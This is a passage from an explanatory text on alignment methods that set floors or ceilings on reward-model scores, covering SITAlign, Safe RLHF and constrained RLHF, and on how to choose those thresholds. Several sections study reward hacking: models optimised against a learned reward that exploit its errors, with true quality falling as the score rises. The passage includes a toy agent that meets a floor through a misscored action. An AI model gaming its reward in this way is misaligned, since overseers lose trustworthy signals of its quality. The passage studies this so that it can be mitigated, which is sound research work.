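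The researchers chose the threshold for harmlessness by experiment. They had Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, write 20 answers to each test prompt, scored the answers with a reward model, sorted the scores into six ranges between −36 and 0, and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged about 90 per cent of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless, so the researchers argued that there was little need to push the score higher.

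In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model. SITAlign had to win or tie at least half the comparisons on harmlessness, and its rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3 per cent better than MOD's. In a similar test with humour as the constrained quality, the gain was about 10 per cent. MOD did better on the constrained qualities, so much of the difference may come from how each method balanced the two qualities in each test. A fairer comparison would adjust MOD's weights until it also just met the 50 per cent threshold.

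*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) takes a similar approach to the reward and cost in Safe RLHF. It leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost by calibrating the decoder, the procedure that picks the tokens.

### A floor on a score is not a floor on quality

All these methods set floors on the output of a reward model, which is only an estimate of what people want. Suppose the toy agent has a fourth action with true rewards of (10, 0), but the reward model for the second objective mistakenly scores it 4. An agent that maximises the first reward with a floor of 4 on the second will choose this action every time, meeting the floor according to the reward model while earning nothing on the second objective. Steering neither favours the misscored action over C nor avoids it.

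There is good evidence that training brings out such errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised against those. Pushing the learned score too far could lower the gold score. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how true quality typically improves at first and then often declines while the learned score keeps rising.

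The KL penalty helps keep the language model close to the answers that people judged, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it has proved inadequate on its own. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that even if we know the learned and true rewards are correlated on the reference model's behaviour, we can't infer from this alone how they relate on behaviour that the reference model never shows. A floor on the learned reward therefore gives no protection when the trained model behaves in those new ways.

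One argument for floors is that stopping at "good enough" puts less pressure on the reward model than maximising its score. Suppose, for illustration, that a learned score of s corresponds to a true quality of s − 0.1s². Quality then peaks at 2.5, when the score is 5. An agent that stops at a floor of 4 reaches a quality of 2.4, while one that pushes the score to 9 reaches only 0.9. A floor of 8 forces the agent past the peak and reduces quality to 1.6. A floor can therefore limit the damage only if it is below the point where higher scores stop meaning higher quality, and if the agent has no other reason to exceed the floor.

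Constrained methods satisfy the second condition only for the rewards with floors. They still maximise the main reward, so the agent can freely exploit errors in it. Infeasible floors have the same problem, because the agent never reaches them and keeps pushing for higher scores. Xiong and Singh's models never met all their floors, so the experiments couldn't test whether stopping at a floor protects quality. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

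In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used thresholds to stop the agent from raising each score beyond its useful range. The thresholds act as ceilings, and Lagrange multipliers set the weights so that each score ends up close to its threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved performance on their evaluation. They also found that correlations between reward models significantly affect where the useful ranges end, so a developer can't safely find each threshold separately.

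Finding such a threshold requires a better measure of quality than the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reproduces the method by training a model to maximise the learned score without a KL penalty and checking its results against a gold model during training. The threshold is the learned score at which the gold score peaks. The constrained run then brings the learned score to that threshold while keeping the model as close as possible to the original. This also avoids the difficulty with the KL penalty in Xiong and Singh's floors, because closeness to the original model is the objective and the threshold applies to the learned score itself.

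Safe RLHF provides the strongest evidence that limits on learned scores can carry over to real quality, because human annotators, not the cost model, found the drop in harmful answers to 2.45 per cent. Dai and colleagues also collected new judgements on the current model's answers in each round, so the cost model didn't rely only on outdated examples. But the cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified only 85.8 per cent of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. With an error rate of about 14 per cent, it couldn't have confirmed a harm rate as low as 2.45 per cent by itself.

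The threshold of −12 in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* is less secure. GPT-4 rated about 90 per cent of answers above it harmless, but those answers came from a model that was not optimised to score well on harmlessness. When a decoder favours tokens that raise the score, more answers may exceed −12 because of errors in the reward model, so the developer would have to repeat the check on the new answers. The same applies to other methods, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with fresh human judgements and hostile prompts, however high its reward-model score.

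Researchers disagree about how hard it is to choose a threshold. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) calls it an open problem for any satisficing task, while *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* considers it fairly easy for a given reward model, with GPT-4 or human feedback as a guide. Xiong and Singh can estimate the weights α from how often people name an objective as the main difference between two answers, but the weights have no effect when the floors are equal, and people must still set the level c or find it by trial and error. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" make the task easier because they mark a point on the scale. Humour and helpfulness have no such boundary, so a developer must decide how funny or helpful an answer needs to be, then find the corresponding score.
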